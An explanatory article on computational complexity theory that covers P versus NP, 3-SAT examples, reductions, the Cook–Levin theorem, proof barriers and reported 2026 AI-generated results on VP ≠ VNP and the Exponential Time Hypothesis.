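# Finding versus checking: the search–verification asymmetry in computational complexity theory

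## What it means to find an answer and to check one

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how many steps and how much memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how quickly those amounts grow as the problem gets bigger. One of its central themes is the difference between finding an answer and checking one. Filling in a hard sudoku can take an evening, but checking the finished grid for repeated digits takes a minute. The field's best-known open question, P versus NP, is roughly whether there are problems whose answers a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Most researchers believe that there are, but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved it.

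### Instances, size and running time

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, such as the long addition taught in school. An instance is one particular input, such as the pair 27 and 89 for a multiplication algorithm, and a problem is the whole family of instances. Wigderson (2009), in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, contrasts single tasks, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, with problems in this sense, such as adding any two integers. Complexity theorists study families because any single instance has a fast algorithm that just prints the right answer. Speed is a meaningful measure only when a method must handle an endless supply of instances.

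The size of an instance, n, is the length of its description in symbols, or a convenient stand-in such as the number of variables in a formula. When the instance is a number, its size is its number of digits, so the size of 1,000,000 is seven, not a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the difference with two old methods. Euclid's algorithm determines whether two numbers share a factor by taking repeated remainders, and needs at most about five remainders per digit, or about 2,000 for a pair of 400-digit numbers. Trial division looks for a factor of x by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on. Even if it stops at the square root of x, a 400-digit number can require around 10²⁰⁰ trials.

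Running time counts basic steps, not seconds. Two instances of the same size can take very different numbers of steps, so theorists usually quote the worst-case running time, which is the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any instance of size n. An algorithm with a very long worst-case running time can still finish quickly on nearly every instance people give it in practice.

Complexity theorists compare growth rates using big-O notation. A function f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) whenever n ≥ n₀. For example, 3n² + 50n is O(n²), because it never exceeds 4n² once n reaches 50. The notation ignores constant factors, which matter a good deal to engineers, because differences in growth rate eventually outweigh them as n increases.

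| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second when n = 100. One that takes 2ⁿ steps finishes in about the same time when n = 20, but takes thirteen days when n = 50 and about 40 trillion years when n = 100. A machine a thousand times faster would increase the largest n that the 2ⁿ algorithm can handle in a given time by only about ten.

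### Finding, deciding and checking

Write x for an instance and y for a candidate solution. A problem then comes down to a relation R(x, y), which holds exactly when y is a correct solution to x. For factoring, R(x, y) holds when y divides x and lies strictly between 1 and x. Theorists normally also require that y be no longer than some fixed power of the length of x, since otherwise just writing the answer down could take forever. Three different tasks go with the same relation:

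- Search: given x, produce a y for which R(x, y) holds, or report that there is none.
- Decision: given x, say whether any such y exists.
- Checking: given both x and y, say whether R(x, y) holds.

In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin used separate names for search and decision problems and included quick checking in the definition of both.

Anyone who can search for a solution can also decide whether one exists, by running the search and seeing whether it finds anything. It is less obvious that anyone who can decide can also search, because a correct "yes" may not reveal a solution. For example, the primality test that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published in 2004 can establish that a number is composite, and so has a nontrivial factor, without finding one. Textbooks nonetheless state most of the theory in terms of decision problems. Tell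 attributes this to convenience and simplicity in the lecture slides *P vs NP*.

### A formula with four variables

The standard example is a problem called 3-SAT, short for three-literal satisfiability. Its instances are logical formulas over variables that can each be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, so a or ¬a ("not a"). A clause joins three literals with ∨ ("or"), and holds if at least one of them is true. The formula is a list of clauses, and a solution is an assignment of true or false to the variables that makes every clause hold. Here is an instance with variables a, b, c and d:

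1. a ∨ b ∨ c
2. ¬a ∨ b ∨ d
3. ¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬d
4. ¬b ∨ c ∨ d
5. ¬b ∨ c ∨ ¬d
6. ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c
7. a ∨ ¬c ∨ d

Checking a proposed answer is easy. Suppose someone proposes a false, b false, c true, d true. Clause 1 holds because c is true, clauses 2, 3 and 6 because a is false, clauses 4 and 5 because b is false, and clause 7 because d is true. This check takes at most 21 lookups, three per clause, and a formula with m clauses takes at most 3m. If all four variables were true instead, clause 6 would fail and the checker would reject the proposal. Rejecting one proposal does not show that the formula has no solution.

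Finding a solution by brute force means going through all 2⁴ = 16 assignments. Each clause rules out exactly two of them, since it fails only when its three literals are all false, and the remaining variable can take either value. No two clauses in this formula rule out the same assignment, so together they rule out fourteen. The two solutions left are the one just checked and the same assignment with b switched to true. With 100 variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments to go through.

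A person working by hand would use deduction instead. Clauses 2 and 3 mean that if a is true, so is b, whatever d is. Clauses 4 and 5 mean that if b is true, so is c. If a were true, b and c would therefore be true too, which clause 6 forbids, so a is false. Clause 1 now requires b or c, and b implies c, so c is true. Clause 7 then makes d true, and b can be either true or false. This gives both solutions without trying any assignments. Because such shortcuts can exist, the size of a search space does not by itself show how hard a problem is. If some method could solve every 3-SAT formula in time bounded by a fixed power of n, P would equal NP.

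Counting gives a shortcut for the decision question. Seven clauses that each rule out two assignments can remove at most fourteen of the sixteen, so at least two must remain. This shows that a solution exists, but not what it is. Adding an eighth clause, a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d, rules out the last two assignments. The correct answer is then "no", and no single assignment can serve as evidence for it.

### Polynomial time and reductions

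P is the class of decision problems that can be solved by an algorithm whose worst-case running time is bounded by a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or 5n³. In *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (1972) proposed regarding a problem as satisfactorily solved once it has such an algorithm. NP is, very roughly, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

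One reason to define efficiency as polynomial time is that an efficient procedure that calls another efficient procedure stays efficient. Another is that the class of problems that can be solved efficiently barely depends on the machine. Recognising a string of length n that consists of some word written twice takes time proportional to n on an idealised computer with two memory tapes and n² on one with a single tape, but both are polynomials. The definition also fitted the algorithms people had. *The History and Status of the P versus NP Question* (Sipser, 1992) reprints a 1966 remark by Michael Rabin that the existing algorithms for the problems he was surveying took either up to about n⁴ steps or 2ⁿ and worse, with little in between.

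The line between polynomial and exponential time is still only a rough guide to practical speed. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use, and some methods with bad worst cases do very well in practice. Jack Edmonds, one of the first to propose the distinction, warned in 1965 against letting any rigid criterion hold back practical algorithms (Sipser also reprints this passage). Introducing a reprint of the 1972 paper, Karp (2010) wrote that the success of many rule-of-thumb methods on supposedly hard problems was still a mystery. It is best to read "in P" as "free of exponential blow-up" and to leave the question of practical speed open.

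Much of what theorists know about difficulty is how hard one problem is relative to another. They compare problems using reductions, which are quick translations of one problem into another. The University of Waterloo's *P vs. NP* gives the standard form, in which a reduction from problem A to problem B is a function f, computable in polynomial time, such that the answer for x in A is "yes" exactly when the answer for f(x) in B is "yes".

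The seven-clause formula can be translated into an instance of the clique problem. An instance of that problem is a network of dots, some pairs of them joined by lines, together with a number k, and the question is whether some k dots are all joined to each other. The translation has one dot for each literal in each clause, 21 in all, and sets k = 7. Two dots are joined if their literals come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as a and ¬a would. Seven mutually joined dots must come from seven different clauses, and because no two of their literals conflict, some assignment makes all seven true and so solves the formula. In the other direction, any solution makes at least one literal true in each clause, and picking one per clause gives seven dots that are all joined. The solution checked earlier yields c from clause 1, ¬a from clauses 2, 3 and 6, ¬b from clauses 4 and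 5, and d from clause 7. *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (Cook, 1971) uses essentially this construction, in a mirror-image version for formulas that are true under every assignment.

So a fast algorithm for clique would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and if 3-SAT has no fast algorithm, neither does clique. The reduction relates the difficulty of the two problems but does not show how hard either one is. Cook also allowed a looser kind of reduction, in which the algorithm for A may query a solver for B many times and treats that solver as an oracle, a black box that returns correct answers instantly. Levin required the translation to preserve solutions as well as yes-or-no answers, as it does in the clique example.

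### Completeness, soundness and coin flips

A verifier is a procedure that reads an instance, receives help from an untrusted party called the prover, and then accepts or rejects. In the simplest case the help is a single string called the certificate, which for 3-SAT is an assignment. Tell states the two conditions that make a verifier useful. Completeness means that if the claim being checked is true, at least one certificate makes the verifier accept. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects every certificate. Either condition is trivial to meet without the other, because a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

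Many useful verifiers are also randomised, meaning that they make random choices as they run. A randomised algorithm is usually required to give the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every instance. This probability is over the algorithm's random choices, not over the instances, so the algorithm may not be mostly wrong on any input. Repeating the run and taking a majority vote makes the chance of error as small as desired. A randomised verifier is sound if it rejects false claims except with some small probability.

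Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* describes verifying that 27 × 89 = 2,403 by doing the multiplication again and comparing the results. Another way is to pick one of the ten smallest primes at random and compare the remainders when each side is divided by it. With 7, the two factors leave remainders 6 and 5, whose product, 30, leaves 2, and 2,403 also leaves 2. A true claim passes with any prime. The false claim 27 × 89 = 2,413 is off by 10, so it passes if the prime is 2 or 5 and fails for the other eight. The check therefore has a 1 in 5 chance of accepting this false claim, and three independent picks reduce that to 1 in 125.

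This checker is not yet sound, because soundness has to hold against every false claim. A prover who knows the list of ten primes can be wrong by exactly their product, 6,469,693,230, and pass every time. Letting the list grow with the numbers fixes this. A nonzero error of n binary digits has fewer than n different prime factors, so if the list holds 3n primes, a random pick misses the error less than a third of the time. The prover has to commit to the claim before the verifier picks the prime.

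### Three meanings of "verify"

The word "verify" covers three different activities in this literature, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

In the phrase "solutions that are easy to verify", "verify" means checking a solution that someone else has found, as with the assignment to a, b, c and d.

Verification can also mean deciding a question without any help. In XRDS's *Invitation to Complexity Theory* (2012), the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich describes P as the sets of assertions that can be efficiently verified "from scratch", without proofs. Redoing a multiplication is this kind of verification, since it can be done without the claimed answer. Whether a proof is supplied hardly matters for a problem in P, but as far as anyone knows, it matters enormously for 3-SAT.

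Engineers use "formal verification" in a different sense, to mean establishing that a program has some property on all inputs. It is quick to check that one list produced by a sorting program is in order and has lost nothing. But the claim that the program sorts every list correctly covers infinitely many inputs, and no algorithm can settle such claims for programs in general. Even a fixed circuit with n input bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the claim that none of them triggers a fault amounts to the claim that a satisfiability problem has no solution, like the formula with the eighth clause added. If someone finds a proof that the program is correct and writes it out in full, the task is again to check something supplied, which a machine can do line by line.

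### Where the question came from

Finding proofs was the original example. In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel imagined a machine that determines whether a logical formula has a proof of n symbols (Gödel, 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*). He wondered how fast the worst-case running time of the best possible machine must grow with n. If it grew only as fast as n or n², he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from formulating the axioms. Gödel thought such slow growth entirely possible, but most complexity theorists today think it unlikely. Sipser reports that nobody knows whether von Neumann replied. The letter came to light only around 1989, according to Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, so the founders of complexity theory worked without it.

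In 1971 Cook showed that every problem with quickly checkable solutions reduces to a question about logical formulas, and that formulas with three literals per group are enough. Karp followed in 1972 with a long list of familiar problems in areas such as routing, packing and scheduling, and showed that either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. Karp later recalled that most of the reductions were easy to find, but he could not classify linear programming, primality or graph isomorphism (whether two networks are the same apart from their labels). Levin independently reached similar results in the Soviet Union, in a two-page paper that the journal received in June 1972 and published in 1973. He named six problems to which every search problem of this type reduces. He also remarked, in a parenthesis, that nobody had yet proved that finding mathematical proofs takes longer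 than verifying them.

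## NP: problems whose solutions can be checked quickly

To turn "quickly checkable" into a definition, theorists have to fix how long a solution may be and how long the check may take. They treat a decision problem as a set L that contains exactly the instances whose answer is "yes". L is in NP if there are a polynomial p and a polynomial-time verifier V such that, for every instance x:

x is in L exactly when some string y with |y| ≤ p(|x|) makes V(x, y) accept.

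The bars denote length. For 3-SAT, x is a formula, y is an assignment and V is the clause-by-clause check. The words "exactly when" express both completeness and soundness. The definition guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP.

NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an imaginary machine that guesses a good y and then runs V. It does not stand for "non-polynomial", and many problems in NP are easy to solve.

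### Why the certificate must be short and the check fast

Without the limit on the length of y, NP would contain problems that no computer can solve. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever halts. But if a program does halt, a complete record of its run is a certificate, and a verifier can check that record in time polynomial in the record's length. Some short programs run for so long before halting that no polynomial in the length of the program limits the length of the record.

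Without the limit on V's running time, the certificate y would be unnecessary. V could solve the problem without it, however long that took, so every solvable problem would be in NP.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because the verifier can ignore y. If an algorithm solves L in polynomial time, V can run it and accept whenever the answer is "yes", so even the empty string serves as a certificate. Wigderson counts the addition of two integers as an NP problem for this reason. Membership in NP therefore limits how hard a problem can be but does not imply that it is hard. Every NP problem can be solved in exponential time, since there are fewer than 2^(p(n)+1) strings of at most p(n) bits and a computer can run V on each of them. The P versus NP question is whether some problem in NP has no polynomial-time alternative to such a search.

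A problem with a known efficient algorithm can look much like one without. *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) describes a teacher who has to split a class into compatible pairs. With 40 students there are more than 300 billion trillion ways to pair them up, but an algorithm that Jack Edmonds published in 1965 finds a good pairing efficiently. But if the teacher wants compatible groups of three, nobody knows an efficient method, and the problem is one of the hardest in NP.

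### The Cook–Levin theorem

Cook and Levin proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, which gives "hardest in NP" an exact meaning. The proof works because a computer changes very little at each step, so a long list of small conditions can describe an entire run.

We can treat the verifier V for a problem in NP as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape of cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell and is in one of finitely many states. At each step the head reads its cell, and a fixed list of rules determines what it writes, which state it enters and whether it moves one cell left or right. If V takes at most T steps on an instance x of length n, it can reach no more than about T cells, so its run fits in a table with one row for each moment and one column for each cell.

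As a toy example, take a verifier that accepts any certificate containing a 1. In state S the head moves right past each 0, and when it reads a 1 it enters the accepting state A and stays put. This is the table for the certificate 01:

| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, head in S | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 0 | 1, head in S | blank |
| 2 | 0 | 1, head in A | blank |

Now create a true-or-false variable for every statement of the form "at time t, cell j contains s", where s is a symbol, with or without the head in a particular state. Clauses of four kinds make these variables describe an accepting run:

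- Every entry in the table contains exactly one thing.
- The top row contains x and the head in its starting position, and the clauses leave the certificate's cells open.
- Every lower entry follows, by V's rules, from the entry directly above it and that entry's two neighbours.
- The accepting state appears in the bottom row.

The rules about neighbours determine each row of the table from the row above. One of them, in the toy example, is that if at time 0 cell 1 contains 0 with the head in S, cell 2 contains 1 and cell 3 is blank, then at time 1 cell 2 contains 1 with the head in S. Written as a clause, this rule has four literals, which are the three negated conditions and the conclusion. Three adjacent entries are always enough to determine the entry below the middle one because the head moves at most one cell at a time. The number of possible values for an entry depends on V but not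 on x, so each entry needs only a fixed number of clauses, and the formula has on the order of T² clauses. If V takes n² steps, the table has about n⁴ entries, which is polynomial in n and comes to about 100 million when n is 100.

An assignment satisfies the formula exactly when it fills the table with an accepting run of V on x and some certificate y. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when x is in L. Writing the formula doesn't require knowing y, but anyone who finds a satisfying assignment can read y off the top row.

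To reduce this to 3-SAT, we replace each four-literal clause ℓ₁ ∨ ℓ₂ ∨ ℓ₃ ∨ ℓ₄ with the pair ℓ₁ ∨ ℓ₂ ∨ z and ¬z ∨ ℓ₃ ∨ ℓ₄, where z is a new variable. If z is false, ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ must be true, and if z is true, ℓ₃ or ℓ₄ must be true. We split longer clauses by repeating this step, and we can bring shorter ones up to three literals by repeating a literal.

### From 3-SAT to clique

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. The table argument shows this for 3-SAT. It doesn't have to be repeated for other problems, because one reduction followed by another is also a reduction. Clique is in NP, with the list of k dots as its certificate, so the translation from 3-SAT to clique is enough to prove that clique is NP-complete.

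Adding an eighth clause, a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d, to the seven-clause formula with variables a, b, c and d turns it from a "yes" instance into a "no" instance. The network now has 24 dots, one for each literal in each clause, and k rises to 8. There are 252 pairs of dots from different clauses. Each variable occurs three times plain and three times negated, which makes nine contradictory pairs per variable and 36 in total. The other 216 pairs are joined. Eight mutually joined dots would yield an assignment that satisfies all eight clauses, but each of the sixteen possible assignments fails exactly one clause. The largest group of mutually joined dots therefore has seven members.

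Researchers have since linked tens of thousands of problems in this way, according to Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. They include finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other and finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. Other examples, from the 2009 survey, are assembling a DNA sequence from fragments and determining whether a mathematical statement has a short proof. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

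### What would follow if P equalled NP

If P equals NP, then a fast algorithm can solve any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. In principle, companies could quickly compute optimal transport schedules, a machine could learn by finding the smallest program that fits its data, and public-key cryptography would be impossible.

If P = NP, machines could also find mathematical proofs, as Gödel imagined, since a formal proof of limited length is a certificate that V can check. Wigderson guessed in 2009 that Andrew Wiles's 200-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might fill 20,000 pages if written out formally, and that a simple program could check it in one second. AI systems have since begun to find hard proofs without relying on P = NP. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow asks what P = NP would still add, apart from breaking codes. It would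 guarantee, among other things, that one method succeeds on every statement that has a short enough proof. By contrast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) that the OpenAI model behind a mass release of proofs in October 2026 solved about a tenth of the roughly 4,000 open problems it attempted.

Even if P = NP, no algorithm would solve the halting problem, and some problems would still provably need exponential time. P = NP would also not help with problems for which nobody can write down the verifier V. Wigderson thinks scientists could specify far more of their standards for recognising a discovery than they do now, but concedes that outside mathematics those standards are often not fully explicit.

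Even for problems in NP, the practical benefit of P = NP would depend on the algorithm. If the fastest algorithm for 3-SAT took n¹⁰⁰ steps, P would equal NP, but nothing would change in practice. At a billion steps a second, an instance of size 2 would take 40 trillion years. Trying all 2ⁿ assignments would be faster until n reached about 1,000, and by then both methods would need around 10³⁰⁰ steps.

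A proof of P = NP could also be non-constructive, showing that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. Levin got around much of this difficulty with a master program that runs every possible program side by side, giving half of its time to the first, a quarter to the second and so on, and checks each output with V. If the program at position i on the list finds solutions in polynomial time, so does the master program, only about 2^i times more slowly. So if P = NP, the master program, which anyone could write today, solves every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. If a formula has no solution, however, the master program could search forever. Computational Complexity (2018) describes a version that also answers "no" and makes only finitely many mistakes, all on unsatisfiable formulas. The method is still far too slow to use in practice, because a useful program of even 1,000 bits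 could be some 2¹⁰⁰⁰ places down the list.

A proof of P ≠ NP would show that every polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some formulas, but these could be formulas that nobody ever needs to solve. By 2009 the best solvers could often solve competition formulas with a million variables.

### Three barriers to a proof

Proving P ≠ NP means showing that every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some problem in NP, including algorithms nobody has thought of. Theorists have proved that several of their main techniques cannot do this. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, lists three of these results, known as barriers: relativisation (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975), natural proofs (Razborov and Rudich, 1994) and algebrisation (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2008).

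Relativisation concerns diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that no list contains all the real numbers. Using it to separate P from NP would mean going down the list of polynomial-time algorithms and building an NP problem on which each one makes at least one mistake. Such arguments work by simulating the algorithms, and the simulation works just as well if every machine may consult the same oracle. Baker, Gill and Solovay built one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. The first can be an oracle that solves every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is so powerful that guessing a certificate adds nothing. The second contains at most one secret string of each length. Anyone who knows the string can confirm it with a single query, but an algorithm without it may need close to 2ⁿ queries. A proof that works with any oracle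 would contradict one of these constructions, so, as Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, puts it, "relativizing techniques do not suffice".

The natural proofs barrier concerns circuits, which are fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. If circuits for clique need more than polynomially many gates, then P ≠ NP. Razborov proved in 1985 that they do when NOT gates are not allowed. Proofs of this kind usually rely on a property that a large share of all functions have but no function with small circuits has. A computer can also test for the property efficiently, given the function's full table of values. Razborov and Rudich pointed out that such a test would also distinguish true randomness from the output of a pseudorandom generator, a fast procedure whose output is supposed to look random. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers assume, no proof of this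 type can show that a function needs more than polynomially many gates in general circuits. Maier reports that in November 2026 the best lower bounds on general circuits for explicitly described functions were still only a little above three gates per input.

Algebrisation rules out one way around the relativisation barrier. Around 1990, researchers learned to replace logical formulas with polynomials over finite number systems, which let them prove theorems that fail for some oracles. Aaronson and Wigderson then strengthened the oracles by letting machines query a polynomial that extends the oracle's answers. The algebraic theorems still hold with these stronger oracles, but whether P equals NP still depends on the oracle. Combining diagonalisation with this algebraic method is therefore not enough to settle P versus NP.

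None of the barriers shows that a proof is impossible, only that it needs an ingredient these techniques lack.

### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The conjecture compares two functions of an n × n table of numbers. Each is a sum of n! products, one for every way of choosing n entries with no two in the same row or column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. The minus signs allow many terms to cancel, and Gaussian elimination computes the determinant in about n³ steps, but no similarly fast method is known for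 the permanent. If the table uses 1s and 0s to record which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job they can do. Valiant proved that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that circuits can compute with polynomially many additions and multiplications. VNP contains sums of such polynomials over all 0-or-1 settings of some extra variables. Those variables play the role of a certificate, but VNP is defined by the sum over all certificates instead of by whether one works. The permanent is complete for VNP, so proving that it lies outside VP would separate the two classes.

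Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c > 0 (Fortnow, *VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Ignoring the constant, this is n^((log n)^(1/3)). The exponent eventually exceeds any fixed number, so no polynomial number of gates is enough, but it grows slowly and is only about 2.7 when n is a million. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known circuits use about 2ⁿ gates.

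VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, because an algebraic circuit can only add and multiply and must produce the correct polynomial whatever numbers go in. An ordinary program can take advantage of the entries being 0s and 1s, look at individual digits and branch on what it finds, so it might compute the permanent in a way that no algebraic circuit can. Fortnow illustrates the difference with the problem of testing whether a circuit ever gives anything but zero. Plugging in random numbers is a fast test for an algebraic circuit in VP, but the corresponding problem for ordinary logic circuits is NP-complete, and so apparently hard, even with only two layers of gates. VP ≠ VNP does not imply even its closest counterpart for ordinary circuits, which is itself weaker than the claim that NP-complete problems need large circuits.

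Both new proofs end with a diagonalisation, and Aaronson thinks this is how they avoid the natural proofs barrier. But Fortnow sees no technique in them that can handle the full power of ordinary computation.

### What researchers expect

Gasarch has polled researchers on P versus NP three times, with 100 respondents in 2002, 152 in 2012 and 124 in 2019. *Guess Which Way* (2024) gives the share who believed P ≠ NP as 61%, then 83%, then 88%, although Gasarch's own summary in Computational Complexity (2019) puts the last figure at about 80%. The share was 99% among people Gasarch judged to have thought about the problem a lot. In the first poll, 17 of the 79 respondents who predicted when the problem would be solved expected an answer before 2020, according to Gasarch (2002), but none came.

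Much of the confidence in P ≠ NP comes from decades of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem. That argument is somewhat weaker when AI systems discover algorithms that people had missed for just as long. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after AI refuted a stronger conjecture about the time 3-SAT requires, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

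Experts disagree more sharply about how close a proof is. Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) that there was not even a viable approach. He argued that polynomial-time algorithms need not search at all and might exploit some bizarre coincidence, such as a link between cliques and prime-numbered eigenvalues (numbers computed from a network's table of connections). A proof has to rule out every such possibility. One reader objected that Turing's halting theorem also rules out infinitely many algorithms and has a short proof. That is a fair reply to the argument that there are too many algorithms to rule out, but it does not overcome the barriers, since Turing's method is diagonalisation. Fortnow advised starting with far easier targets, such as showing that satisfiability has no algorithm that runs in n² steps, and predicted that those attempts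 would fail too.

By late November Aaronson had come to the opposite view. The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI released a proof that the fastest possible method of multiplying two n × n tables takes about n^(9/4) arithmetic operations. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson 2026), he wrote that he had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". These results are good evidence that AI can prove lower bounds that people could not. They are weaker evidence about P versus NP, because both concern only the number of arithmetic operations. On 3 December Fortnow repeated that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

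## How large the gap between finding and checking is known to be

While P versus NP remains open, the only way to measure the gap is to compare the fastest known method of finding a solution with the fastest known method of checking one. Checking a proposed solution to a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses takes at most 1,200 lookups, three per clause, and no checker can do much better because it has to read the formula. The time needed to find a solution by the fastest known method has fallen several times since the 1980s. It fell again in October 2026, which refuted an assumption that hundreds of papers had relied on.

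### Exponential algorithms for 3-SAT

Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. A simple improvement is to branch on a clause. The clause a ∨ b ∨ c is satisfied if a is true, if a is false and b is true, or if a and b are false and c is true. These branches leave n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 variables unassigned, so the running time obeys T(n) = T(n−1) + T(n−2) + T(n−3) and grows as about 1.84ⁿ.

Monien and Speckenmeyer improved on this in 1985. Suppose that setting a few variables satisfies every clause in which they occur. The clauses that remain all come from the original formula, so if it had a solution, they still do, and the algorithm can keep the setting without trying alternatives. Otherwise, the setting leaves some clause with at most two undecided literals, and branching on that clause gives T(n) = T(n−1) + T(n−2). This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, so the running time grows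 as φⁿ, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. The consultant John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, uses this algorithm to show that 3-SAT never needed exhaustive search. (He is not the Cook of the Cook–Levin theorem.)

In 1999 Uwe Schöning found an even simpler method. It starts from a random assignment, repeatedly picks any clause that fails and flips one of its variables at random, and starts over after 3n flips without success. This takes about (4/3)ⁿ steps. By 2019 other randomised algorithms had brought the base down to about 1.307. The times below assume 100 variables, 400 clauses and a billion steps a second, and ignore smaller factors.

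| Method | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying all assignments, 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| Branching (1985), 1.618ⁿ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 25,000 years |
| Random flips (1999), 1.333ⁿ | 3 × 10¹² | 52 minutes |
| Best base by 2019, 1.307ⁿ | 4 × 10¹¹ | 7 minutes |
| Checking one assignment | 1,200 | about a microsecond |

Doubling the formula to 200 variables and 800 clauses doubles the checking time but increases the search time from seven minutes to nearly six million years. These search times are worst-case guarantees, and practical solvers often do far better.

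### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that the base, which has fallen from 2 to 1.307, cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that there is a constant ε > 0 for which no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would hold even if 3-SAT took only 2^(√n) steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the literature contains hundreds if not thousands of lower bounds that assume ETH.

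Molter (2026) recounts in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* that OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes ETH on 26 October 2026, and that Anthropic independently reported another later that month. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula, and so also decide whether one exists. Both take 2^(O(n·log log n / √log n)) time, with logarithms to base 2. For any fixed ε > 0, this exponent is smaller than εn once n is large enough. Anthropic's paper also gives a bound for a formula with m clauses, which Firbas and Sorge (2026) state in *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* as 2^(a·m/√log m) for some constant a.

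Each algorithm starts by writing the number of satisfying assignments as a sum with one term per assignment. Each term is a product of one number per clause, 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails, so the term is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other. Adding the terms one at a time takes 2ⁿ steps, but rearranging a sum can save work. For example, ac + ad + bc + bd needs four multiplications as written and only one as (a + b)(c + d).

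*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) is about Anthropic's method of rearranging the sum. The algorithm gives each clause its own copies of its variables and adds tests that force the copies to agree. It then groups the clauses into K clusters. Each pair of clusters shares a string of bits on which their copies must agree, and each cluster has a table with a number for every setting of its bits. With three clusters, matrix multiplication can compute the sum. If each shared string has N possible values, the sum has N³ terms, and fast matrix multiplication avoids going through them individually. With more clusters, the algorithm rewrites a group of agreement tests as an exact sum of positive and negative terms, each of which can be summed in an order that takes little computation. It then merges clusters and repeats the process on the smaller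 network.

The √log m also comes from the recursion. Each extra level squares K, the number of clusters the method can handle, and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by about 1/√2. After ℓ levels, K is roughly 2^(2^ℓ), so ℓ is about log log K and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of (√2)^(log log K) = √log K. The algorithm makes K a fixed power of m, so the saving grows as √log m. If a formula has many more clauses than variables, a step called sparsification first splits it into a limited number of formulas with fewer clauses. This step accounts for the extra log log n in the general bound.

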